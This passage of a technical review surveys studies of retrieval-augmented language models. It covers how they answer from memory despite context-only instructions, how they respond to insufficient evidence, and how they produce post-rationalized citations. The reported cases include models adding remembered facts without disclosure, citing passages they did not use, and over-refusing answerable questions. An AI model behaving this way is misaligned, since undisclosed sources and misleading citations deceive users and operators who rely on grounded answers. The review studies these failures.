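The study tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on 1,274 questions from HotpotQA, 1,415 from DisentQA and 231 of its own. Each prompt contained between one and 1,000 passages, at most one of which was relevant.

No model got all nine responses right on more than half the questions in any set, and the smallest Llama model sometimes did so on almost none. But this standard is severe, since a model with an independent 90 percent chance of getting each response right would get all nine right on only 39 percent of questions.

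With matching passages, the context-exclusive prompt lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by up to 12.1 points for the smaller Qwen model and 4.1 points for the smaller Llama. The passages contained the answer, so forbidding the models to use memory should not have lowered accuracy if they had been answering from the text alone.

One explanation is that the models had been drawing on memory when the prompt allowed it. Another is that permission to decline made them too cautious. Wu and colleagues sampled questions that a model got wrong only under the context-exclusive prompt, and found that between 52 and 98 percent of the errors were "I don't know", depending on the model and question set. For people who want answers based only on the supplied evidence, an unnecessary refusal is still better than a fact recalled from memory without disclosure.

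With conflicting passages, the context-exclusive prompt had opposite effects on the two model families. Compared with the other two prompts, it lowered accuracy by up to 10.2 points for the Llama models and raised it by almost 20 points for the Qwen models.

The effect of the instruction also depended on the amount of text. Under the context-exclusive prompt with off-topic passages, the Llama models' accuracy fell by up to 60.1 points as the number of passages grew, while the Qwen models' accuracy barely fell. Part of the Llama drop may come from the scoring, which counted a response only if the model had also answered the same question correctly with matching passages.

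When the prompt allowed answers from memory, the model also seemed to rely on memory more as the input got longer. One question asked whether plants make their food by "photosynthesis or moonthesis". With one off-topic passage, the model answered "No". With 1,000, it explained photosynthesis correctly from memory but didn't use the required output format. Wu and colleagues call this laziness, meaning that the model stops searching the text and answers from memory. The missing format suggests that the instructions may also have lost their effect, which would be a problem for any pipeline that relies on one sentence at the top of a long prompt.

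### What an instruction can change

The formula for an evidence bottleneck shows why an instruction is a different kind of safeguard. If I is the instruction, the answer becomes

A = f(I, Q, S; w)

Adding "use only the text below" puts a new term in the formula but doesn't remove the weights w, whereas withholding the source text D does remove D. The instruction can change how much the model uses its memory, often by a large amount, but the facts in the weights remain available to the computation. Similarly, in the memory-only task, telling GPT-5.2 to ignore a passage was far less effective than leaving the passage out would have been.

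In practice, the remaining errors are sometimes small enough to accept. Under Jeripity Venkata's document-only prompt, all five models followed the false sentence in at least 91 percent of replies at every level of popularity, even with unclear replies counted against them. In *Task Matters*, OLMo2-7B lost only 1.7 points on the passage-only task when the passage was implausible, and Qwen2.5-14B came within 2 points of its normal score when the conflicting passage included an explanation. Copying scores hardly dropped, so this kind of conflict poses little risk to a pipeline that only needs to quote the relevant sentence.

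These figures are encouraging for an operator whose documents resemble the test material and who can tolerate a few errors. They don't carry over easily to other documents. The same Qwen2.5-14B lost 45.8 points on implausible passages, and an operator cannot know in advance which true but surprising documents a model will treat as implausible. The figures also come from passages that contain an answer, so they are little evidence of whether a model will report that the evidence is insufficient.

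## Correct answers from insufficient evidence

Conflict tests cannot detect silent supplementation, because an answer from memory can be consistent with the evidence. For example, if a passage places Australia's capital between Sydney and Melbourne without naming it, the answer "Canberra" does not contradict the passage. To detect supplementation, researchers have to establish that the evidence does not settle a question and then measure how often models answer it correctly anyway.

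Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, tested the leading models of mid-2024 on questions that came with too little evidence to answer them. The models still answered between a third and three-fifths of these questions correctly, depending on the model and the question set.

### When evidence is sufficient

The definition applies to a question and its context, which is the text supplied with it. The context is sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. "Plausible" only means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks for somebody's birthplace. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, and a false passage can be sufficient. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is sufficient context for a question about Australia's capital. A context is insufficient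 if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question requires specialized knowledge that the context lacks.

The definition requires the context to supply the connections between facts. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to determine where Bob was born. The context would also have to say, for example, that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

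Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context allows some reliance on background knowledge. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context counts as sufficient once it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, although the reader has to know where Marseille is. A model may therefore still need to recall a fact from memory when the context is "sufficient", and the study's figures for insufficient context exclude such cases.

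The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts in bulk as sufficient or insufficient. They gave it the question and the context but not the true answer. On 115 difficult examples that people had labeled, it was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for checking whether the context contained the true answer. Its precision and recall imply that it made about eight mistakes, and that in roughly half of them it called a sufficient context insufficient.

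### How often models answered anyway

The main experiments used three sets of questions:

- FreshQA has 452 questions about facts that can change over time, with web pages that people chose to support the answers. The rater judged 77 percent of the contexts sufficient.
- Musique supplied 500 questions that combine two to four facts, each with 20 snippets of text. The rater judged 45 percent of these contexts sufficient.
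- HotpotQA supplied 500 questions about Wikipedia articles, many of which also combine facts. The context was the top five retrieved passages, and it was sufficient about 44 percent of the time.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the context was insufficient, with the percentage for sufficient contexts in brackets.

| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.1 (89.1) | 61.4 (83.4) | 59.5 (71.9) |
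| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2 (89.1) | 49.5 (83.4) | 49.4 (67.5) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3 (73.1) | 40.4 (74.0) | 38.3 (66.7) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9 (27.5) | 10.1 (23.3) | 37.9 (64.1) |

The paper summarizes leading models' results as 35 to 62 percent. Those models date from May to August 2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

The rate also depends heavily on the questions. Of the 115 human-labeled examples, 52 had insufficient context. GPT-4o answered 12 of these correctly, and the other four models each answered 4 or 5 correctly. The researchers had picked these questions to be hard to answer without the right context, so memory was less useful. An operator can't assume that either set of figures applies to another collection of documents.

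### Memory, luck and mislabeled contexts

A model that answers correctly from insufficient context may not have remembered the answer. Joren and colleagues read such answers and sorted them into eight types. The table gives their examples for six of these types, with the most likely source of the correct answer in the last column.

| Type | Example | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year? | memory or a coin flip |
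| Limited choice | Which of two bands has more members? | memory or a guess |
| Several facts, connection missing | Who first voiced the character whose series the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to? | inference from the context |
| Several facts, one missing | What role did the star of *Claudine's Return* play in *Married... with Children*? | context plus memory |
| Too many steps | How many cyclists won all three of the main women's stage races in one year? | long reasoning over lists |
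| Ambiguous question | Who is the spouse of a cast member of *King of the Mountain*? | a lucky interpretation |

The remaining two types are mistakes by the rater or the grader, and questions that the model can already answer closed-book.

The *Claudine's Return* example is the clearest case of a model filling a gap in the evidence from memory without saying so. The context lists the film's actresses but contains nothing about the television comedy *Married... with Children*. The model has to take an actress's name from the context and remember which character she played in the comedy. A reader can't confirm the answer from the context alone.

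The Mickey Mouse example is less serious. The context states that *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons. It doesn't state that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series, but the title makes that obvious. Anyone who allows a model to use common sense when answering would probably allow this inference. In the cycling example, the context lists races and their winners, so a model may be able to answer by comparing the lists, without using any remembered facts.

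The paper doesn't report how many answers fell into each type, so the share that came from memory is unknown. The text says that recalling answers from training explains only part of the result, but the table caption says that recall explains most of it.

Luck and labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain the highest rates. Even if every question were yes-or-no, guessing would get only about half right, and GPT-4o exceeded that on two of the three sets. To explain these rates, labeling errors would have to be much more common than they were on the 115 examples, where only about 4 of the 53 contexts the rater called insufficient were sufficient. They may well be more common on Musique, where a rater has to follow several steps. Memory clearly helped on HotpotQA, since GPT-4o answered 48 percent of all HotpotQA questions correctly without any context, though the researchers note that some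 of these were easy to guess.

A more recent test estimates how often a model can be right about something it has never read. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 300 questions about features of the video game *Minecraft* that its wiki documented only after March 2025. GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model whose training data ends in June 2024, scored 19.8 percent without any documents, with half credit for partly correct answers. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to guesses based on the game's older rules. For example, if iron tools accept a certain enchantment, new copper tools probably do too. Such a guess is partly luck, but it also depends on remembered facts about iron tools, so checking only whether the model remembered the answer itself would miss the role of memory.

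### What closed-book filters miss

Joren and colleagues tried to exclude memory by discarding every question that the model got right closed-book, but found that the models still correctly answered many of the remaining questions from insufficient context. They call this surprising and don't give a figure. There are several possible explanations.

The most important one for an evidence bottleneck is that neither source needs to hold the whole answer. Let N be the set of facts that a question needs, E the facts that the evidence states, and M the facts that the model remembers. Leaving luck aside, the model can answer

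- closed-book if N ⊆ M
- from the evidence alone if N ⊆ E
- from both together if N ⊆ E ∪ M

In the *Claudine's Return* example, N contains the name of the film's star and her role in the comedy. Suppose the model remembers the comedy's cast but has never learned who starred in this film. It can't answer the question closed-book, so the filter keeps the question. When given the context, the model can find the star's name there and recall her role from memory. The filter removes only questions that the model can answer entirely from memory, so it misses those where the model uses memory to fill gaps in the evidence.

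Another explanation is that a model may have memorized an answer but decline to give it. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every FreshQA question when it had no context, probably because the questions ask about changing facts. Filtering out the questions it answered correctly without context would therefore remove nothing from that set, however many answers it had memorized.

Correct answers that remain after filtering can also be lucky guesses. Suppose a model guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions without the context. It gets about 50 right, and the filter removes those. If it guesses again on the other 50 with the context, it gets about 25 right, although its knowledge hasn't changed.

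A correct closed-book answer is good evidence that a model could have used memory, but a model that answers wrongly may still use memory when the context supplies a name it needs to recall the rest. Tests that give the model a random context, like the one by Creswell and Shanahan, miss these cases too, because a random context doesn't supply that name.

A tester could instead ask for the missing fact separately, such as which role a given actress played in the comedy, or change the fact that the context supplies. If the tester replaces the film's star with a different actress from the comedy, and the answer changes to that actress's role, the model must have supplied the role from memory. This model would pass a sensitivity test, because its answer changes correctly with the context.

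### Models told to decline

Telling a model to decline when the evidence is insufficient may stop it from answering from memory. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) told models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to extract the answer from the retrieved documents, or to output "NO-RES" if none of them contained it. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruct models, which have been further trained to follow instructions.

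The base models were usually more accurate than the instruct versions. On TriviaQA with one retrieved document, Llama 2 7B answered 55.9 percent of questions correctly in its base version and 32.6 percent in its instruct version. But the base version seldom declined to answer when the documents lacked the answer, and it often gave the right answer from memory. The instruct version declined more often, but only 30.2 percent of the time when its one document lacked the answer. Both versions declined less often as the number of documents grew.

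A model with a good memory can raise its accuracy score by breaking the instruction. This explains only part of the base models' lead, because they stayed ahead when Cuconasu and colleagues removed the instruction to decline. The instruct models also often wrote long replies when the task required a short answer, particularly in their usual chat format. The researchers don't object to answering from memory in general, since a company might want to use both training and retrieval to get the most accurate answers. They object to it here because it goes against the instructions in the prompt.

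The newer Llama model in Fasolino's experiment followed a similar instruction perfectly when its passages were off-topic. It could also follow the instruction with ordinary retrieved passages. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" with no passages but "Not enough information" when the search found no useful passage. The two studies differ in their documents as well as their models. Cuconasu and colleagues used documents that a search ranked as most similar to the question, and a model is probably more likely to break the instruction when documents nearly answer the question than when they are unrelated to it.

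### Remembered content in long answers

In a long answer, a model can add remembered facts even when the evidence provides plenty of material. In the nine-model study by Tao and colleagues, the average share of statements that did not follow from the context fell from 44 percent with 10 sentences of context to about a third with 30, and stayed there up to 50. Claude 3 Opus's share fell from 52 to 28 percent between 10 and 50 sentences, but GPT-4o's stayed between 31 and 33 percent throughout.

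The models added outside material even though none of them used all the evidence they were given. With longer contexts they drew mainly on the early sentences, so a reply could leave out facts from the end of the context while adding others that the context never mentioned. The prompt was open-ended, and many users would welcome the additions. But for someone who wants a summary of the documents, the reply is incomplete and includes outside material without marking which statements came from the documents.

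### Newer models

DeclineCraft, published in October 2026, has the most recent figures on whether models report that they lack an answer. It tests 27 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, but none of the largest commercial ones. The searchable documents are *Minecraft* wiki pages as they stood on March 31, 2025. The benchmark has 700 questions that are answerable from those pages and 300 about features added later. One of the 300 is how many armor points copper horse armor provides, but the retrieved pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

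The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model said it lacked the information. A model could get a perfect score on these by never answering anything, so the last column gives the percentage of answerable questions that each model attempted after one search.

| Model | No documents | One search | Up to three searches | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
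| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 95.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7 | 73.7 | 66.0 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0 | 70.3 | 52.7 | 97.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0 | 33.0 | 24.7 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 99.4 |
| Average of all 40 setups | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 | 97.3 |

Retrieved pages that didn't contain the answer made most models much more likely to decline to answer. Further searches partly reversed this effect. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after more searches it found a page about Magma Cubes and based its answer on that. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly more likely to decline.

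These figures show how readily a model fills a gap in its evidence. They don't measure silent supplementation directly, because the missing facts are too recent for the models to remember and any answer is a guess. A model that guesses when it remembers nothing relevant will probably also respond when it does remember the answer, although the benchmark doesn't test this.

Some models also claimed that things they didn't know about did not exist. Copper horse armor provides four armor points, but Qwen3 32B replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide none. With one search, such denials made up about 14 percent of all responses to the unanswerable questions.

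*HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests models that search in several steps. The main difficulty is getting them to refuse, but when they do, they usually identify the correct reason. This suggests that a model may detect that its evidence is incomplete and still answer.

### Whether filling the gap is a fault

Joren and colleagues say the ideal system answers correctly whenever the context is enough "when combined with the model's parametric knowledge", and otherwise declines or asks for more information. By this standard, a correct answer to the *Claudine's Return* question is a success. Thakur and colleagues also treat memory and retrieved text as equally valid bases for an answer.

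Other papers count the same behavior as an error. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) has a category called "Parametric Overreliance", which covers answers from memory even when the remembered facts are true. In its example, a model calculates an answer using financial knowledge from its training when it should have said that it couldn't answer. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) classifies an answer as unsupported if the supplied context does not support it, even if it is correct.

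The disagreement also affects how researchers describe refusals. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) warns that unhelpful documents can lead models to "over-refuse" questions whose answers they know. By that standard, Fasolino's model failed when it declined to answer the question about Kaepernick, but an operator who had asked for answers only from the documents would call the refusal correct. Thakur and colleagues report that a context-only prompt from the refusal test *RefusalBench* (2025) made models refuse many answerable questions. Some of those refusals may have been right for a model limited to its context, because the default search missed the relevant passage for 9 percent of the answerable questions.

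A training method called *ERA* (2026) takes a position in between. If the model knows the answer and the retrieved text is unhelpful, training favors the remembered answer. If neither the model's memory nor the retrieved text contains the answer, training discourages even the true answer, because the model could only have guessed it. The method doesn't seem to account for cases where memory and evidence each hold half of the answer. Taken literally, it would discourage the correct answer to the *Claudine's Return* question, since neither source alone contains it.

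The best argument for allowing supplementation is that refusing loses correct answers. The rater found 55.4 percent of the Musique contexts insufficient, and GPT-4o answered 61.4 percent of those questions correctly. A system that declined all of them would lose correct answers to about 34 percent of all the questions and avoid wrong answers to at most 21 percent. This is why Joren and colleagues advise against declining every question whose context the rater finds insufficient. Their method uses the rater's label and the model's confidence to predict which answers are likely to be wrong, and declines only those. This raised the accuracy of the remaining answers by 2 to 10 percent, but it lets through answers the model remembers confidently, whether or not the evidence supports them.

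That is a reasonable trade for somebody who wants as many correct answers as possible, but it is harder to justify when memory is less reliable. On the 52 hand-labeled questions with insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 5 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 5 correct and 19 wrong. GPT-4o did better, with 12 correct and 8 wrong. A reader who checked the evidence would find no support for any of these answers, so checking would not show which ones were correct.

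Even a perfect memory would not solve the problem for someone who treats the selected passages as the explanation of the answer. The passages would still not explain the answers to the 34 percent of Musique questions that GPT-4o answered correctly from insufficient context. An operator who needs such explanations has to give up those answers or require the model to state which facts it added.

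## Citations to passages the answer did not depend on

Many systems cite a source for each statement they make, usually with a number that points to a retrieved passage. But a model can ignore the retrieved passages, answer from memory, and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. A reader who sees the citation may wrongly assume that the statement came from the cited passage.

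### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and two documents. Document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, and document 2 mentions only that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites a document, which could happen in three ways:

- The model reads the answer in document 1 and cites document 1.
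- The model remembers the answer, finds that document 1 agrees, and cites document 1.
- The model remembers the answer and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there.

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim. It is faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the claim. Citing document 1 is correct, but it is faithful only if the model got the answer from it. A reader who compares the answer with document 1 can't tell whether it did, because the output is the same either way. Citing document 2 is incorrect, and a reader can find that out by opening it.

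The researchers give two conditions that a faithful citation must meet. First, if the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should either change its statement or arrive at it in a different way. This is hard to test from the outside. A model that read "Berlin" in document 1 might still answer "Berlin" from memory once that sentence was gone, so an unchanged answer wouldn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not change what the model cites, as long as the answer stays the same. The experiment tests the second condition.

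### Planting words in other documents

The experiment tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them, on 1,444 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with five retrieved Wikipedia passages of about 100 tokens. Cohere's standard prompt makes the model predict which documents are relevant, then which to cite, write an answer without citations, and write it again with citations. The model therefore adds citations to an answer it has already drafted, although it has the documents throughout.

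One of the questions was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The test went as follows:

1. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited documents 1 and 2 for the name.
2. The researchers copied the name to the end of a document about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. They added this document to the others and had the model answer again.
4. They checked whether the model now cited the altered document for "Carl Weathers".

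It did, alongside documents 1 and 2. The researchers count this as post-rationalization because they assume that a name without context is no reason to cite a document.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* altered three kinds of document: those from unrelated questions, those the model had judged relevant but never cited, and those it had cited for a different statement. The copied text was usually about four tokens long. The paper discarded cases in which the original statement did not reappear in the new answer, because the citations could no longer be compared. The table gives the counts from the published version (2025), and the last column adds the share of all cases, including the discarded ones.

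| Altered document | Cases | Statement reappeared | Altered document cited | Share of reappearing | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The paper's claim that up to 57 percent of citations are post-rationalized comes from the second row. That wording is misleading. The figure is the share of cases in which Command R+ cited a document after the researchers had planted words in it, under the condition where that share was highest, and not a share of the citations the model normally produces. Even if all of the model's original citations had been faithful, the experiment would not have shown it.

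The flagged citations also resemble the nightlife citation more than the correct but unfaithful one. An address by Nixon does not support any claim about *Rocky*, even with an actor's name at the end, so the experiment mostly found incorrect citations. It is evidence that Command R+ sometimes picks its citations by matching words. A model that does this could also produce correct citations to passages it did not use for its answer, but the experiment did not measure how often that happens.

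### What the test can attribute to memory

Post-rationalization is defined as answering from memory and then adding a citation to fit the answer. Planting words tests only whether the citation was added to fit. Documents 1 and 2 were still in the input when the model answered again, so it could have read "Carl Weathers" there and then also cited every other document that contained the name. That answer would still count as post-rationalized, even though it came entirely from the evidence.

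The published version includes another relevant check, though it was meant to confirm that the altered documents did not contain the claim. For the 679 cases in which the model had cited an altered document, the researchers asked the question again with less evidence. The model gave the original statement in 115 cases (17 percent) when it had only the altered document, and in 261 (38 percent) when it had all the documents it had originally cited for the statement.

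Wallat and colleagues note that the 17 percent may come from memory, but that the planted words may also have served as a hint. Someone who half remembers the cast of *Rocky*, for example, might recognize the right name at the end of a speech by Nixon. If the model had been answering from memory whatever the documents contained, it should have given the same statement with the altered document alone, but in the other 83 percent of cases it didn't. This is some evidence that most of these answers depended on the documents, but it is weak because the statement also failed to reappear in most cases when the model had the original documents.

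*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests memory more directly by applying the substitution test of 2021 to cited claims. The method replaces a value from the answer with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and attributes the claim to memory if the model still gives the original value. It discards cases where the model gives both values or neither, and excludes values that appear in the question. In the *Rocky* example, the test would replace Carl Weathers's name with another actor's in every passage, so a model that still answered "Carl Weathers" could not have read the name anywhere. Like other conflict tests, this one can miss what memory contributes when the passages agree with it.

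### The missing control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the planting test with a control. The earlier study had counted how often the model cited a document after the researchers planted words in it. But the model might have cited some of those documents anyway, so Khan and Bhuyan also ran the test without the planted words and subtracted:

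attributable rate = P(cited | words planted) − P(cited | no words planted)

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control rate must be zero. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and the researchers made the model always choose its most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim. For a passage from an unrelated question, the researchers had to measure the rate, which was 0.2 percent (17 of 7,625 cases).

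The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages because they were cited, so the control rate is 100 percent if a citation anywhere in the new answer counts. After planting, the smaller model they tested cited 79 to 90 percent of them. Subtracting the control rate gives an attributable rate of −10 to −21 points, whereas the uncontrolled figure would have suggested widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the claim whose words they had planted, the rate was 11 to 20 percent, though three of the four question sets had few questions of this kind.

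In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

### An ordinary model and three search agents

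Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other groups had trained from it. A search agent is a model that writes its own search queries and reads the results before it answers. These three learned to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search, but none of the three received rewards for its citations.

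The researchers took about 500 questions from each of four sets: Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID, which use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth, which uses web text. Every model received the same five passages and the same prompt, with instructions to use only those passages, end each sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. A program copied the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence into another passage.

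The table gives the attributable rates, in percent, for retrieved passages that the model had not cited. This was the researchers' main measure.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

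Khan and Bhuyan summarize the first column as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That matches the rates for Natural Questions and HAGRID, but QAMPARI's is closer to one in eleven, and the three sets together come to about one in eight. As in the earlier study, these figures count citations that moved after planting, so they don't measure how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. The rate for RAGTruth is much lower for every model. Its passages come from the web and its answers are longer, and the researchers could not tell which of these lowered the rate.

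The agents did no better than the model they came from. Only one of the twelve comparisons was statistically significant, and in that one R-Search did 3.0 points worse than the original model on RAGTruth. R-Search was also slightly worse on the other three sets. The agents probably did not improve because they get the full reward for a correct answer whichever passage they cite.

This result rules out a large improvement but not a moderate one. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, which is half the ordinary model's rate on Natural Questions. On that set, the 95 percent confidence interval for Search-R1 runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so training could have nearly halved the rate. The intervals for RAGTruth are much narrower and allow only a small improvement, but the ordinary model's rate there was already low.

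The agents also could not search, as they normally would, and had to use an unfamiliar answer format. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the ordinary model, possibly because it would normally have searched again. The results cover only the questions that each model answered in the required format. The study also had no version trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of further training in general.

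### Why 57 percent and 14 percent differ

The missing control probably explains little of the gap between the two studies. The 57 percent comes from relevant passages that the model had not cited, and for those the control rate is zero if the model's output doesn't vary at random. The 100 percent control rate does not apply even to passages cited elsewhere in the answer, because the 2024 study counted only citations for the statement whose words it had planted.

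Part of the gap comes from the cases the 2024 study discarded. Khan and Bhuyan scored every case, because a statement's reappearance does not show what effect planting had. Even with no words planted, the four words came back in 60 to 74 percent of answers. If the 2024 study had also kept every case, its figure could have been as low as 39 percent instead of 57.

Much of the rest probably comes from the number of citations allowed. Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered document and keep the others, as it did with Nixon's address. Qwen had to choose one passage per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only in place of the original. A relevant passage that contains the right name is plausible as a third or fourth citation, but much less plausible as the only one.

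The results for unrelated passages fit this explanation. An off-topic passage is a poor citation under either rule, and the two studies report similar rates for such passages, with 12 percent for Command R+ and 10.8 percent for Qwen on Natural Questions. But the studies also differed in their models, planted words and retrieval, and nobody has run both citation rules on one model, so the explanation remains a guess.

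Khan and Bhuyan's figures deserve more weight as an estimate of how often matching words can draw a citation away from the passage that supports a claim, because they have a control, cover four question sets, count every case and come with confidence intervals. The 2024 figures are still relevant to systems that cite several passages for each statement, because a reader may open the one that doesn't belong. Both studies used models from 2024, so neither gives a rate for current commercial systems.

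Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that their figures may overstate the problem. Once the plot summary contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the", a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions by citing the summary. They have not checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand, which would show how often this interpretation is reasonable.

### How a model decides to cite

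van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. (Heuss also worked on the 2024 study.) They gave the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, to find out which of them made the model add a citation.

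One important influence on the citation was whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. When "Uganda" appeared in both, the model's internal representation of the word in the question carried a signal that later affected the citation. If the model had cited the document because it found the answer there, the representation of the answer should have been among the strongest influences, but it was not.

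The researchers also amplified the relevant components by 20 percent, which restored more than 90 percent of missing citations and had a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct. They suggest that citing and answering may be separate processes that run in parallel. This fits the planting results, but they did not trace how the model produces its answers, so the two processes could still overlap. The main analysis also covers only one small model with one document at a time.

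### Evidence chosen to fit an answer

An extract-then-answer system can still post-rationalize, even though it picks the evidence before it writes the answer. The selector's memory can influence which evidence it picks, as in DeepMind's pipeline.

Suppose a report on a drug trial states that the drug lowered blood pressure, and elsewhere that the effect disappeared after six months. A selector that has learned in training that the drug is effective might pass on only the first statement. The answerer then reports that the drug works, and the selection supports this. The answerer may not have used its own memory, and it would pass any test that checks whether its answer changes when the selection does. Such a test would not detect that the selector's memory affected which statement the answerer received.

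*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that search agents similarly use retrieval mainly to find support for their own hypotheses. It traced where the key information in each search query first appeared, and this information mostly came from the model's own reasoning rather than from earlier search results. The agents often failed to use evidence for the correct answer even after retrieving it. Passages found by searching from a hypothesis are weaker evidence that the answer came from the documents, though searching this way is not a fault in itself, since people do it too.

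One way to test the evidence a model identifies is to remove it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) has a model judge a claim and identify its evidence, then removes that evidence to see whether the verdict depended on it. This test needs a control, because removing any text can lower accuracy. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026), a study of agents that search a network of linked facts, therefore compares removing the cited items with removing an equal number of uncited ones.

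Removing the cited evidence can show that the answer didn't need it, but not that the model ignored it. A model that still answers "Berlin" without document 1 may have switched to memory only because the document was gone. A test for the drug example would instead change the document, for instance by reversing the finding in the first sentence, and check which sentences the selector passes on. If the selector drops the sentence once it contradicts the remembered answer, it is probably choosing evidence to fit that answer.

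### When a correct citation is enough

A reader who only wants to know whether a statement is true may not care how the model arrived at it. If document 1 is reliable and gives Berlin as the capital, the reader can believe the answer whether the model read it there or remembered it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* between sources that corroborate an output and sources that contributed to it. A lawyer checking that a generated document complies with local law needs corroborating sources, which the model may never have seen. The contributing sources in the paper are mainly training data, but the distinction also applies to retrieved passages.

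This reply is right when a reader is checking a single statement. Wallat and colleagues argue that readers need faithful citations to judge an answer by the credibility of its sources. But a credible source that supports a statement is a reason to believe it, no matter how the model produced the statement.

The reply works only if the citation is correct and the reader checks it. The planted citations were mostly incorrect, and a hurried reader who opened the Batman summary would find the words "Heath Ledger plays the" and might stop there. Many readers don't open citations. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* describes a 2025 study in which participants trusted answers more when the answers came with citations, even random ones. Participants who opened the citations trusted the answers less.

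A correct citation is also not enough for a reader who wants to know what the documents as a whole show. In the drug example, the cited sentence is genuine and supports the answer, but the reader never learns that the effect wore off. If the answer came from memory, an operator who replaces the cited passage may find that the answer stays the same, even though every citation check before the update would have passed. A developer trying to correct a wrong answer needs to know what produced it, and a source that merely agrees with the answer doesn't show that.

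Wallat and colleagues recommend that a statement from memory should either have no citation or list "model memory" as its source. This would give all of these people what they need, but only if the model can tell where its statements came from. If its citations depend largely on matching names, as van Dort and Heuss found in Llama, a "model memory" label could be as unreliable as the citations.

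## Reducing the use of memory inside the model

When researchers test answers and citations, they have to infer from a model's output whether it used its memory. Researchers who have the weights can change the computation, either by switching off the parts that seem to supply remembered facts or by training a new model that relies less on storing them. These methods reduce the contribution of memory and let researchers measure part of it, but none of the studies shows that they eliminate it.

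### Switching parts off

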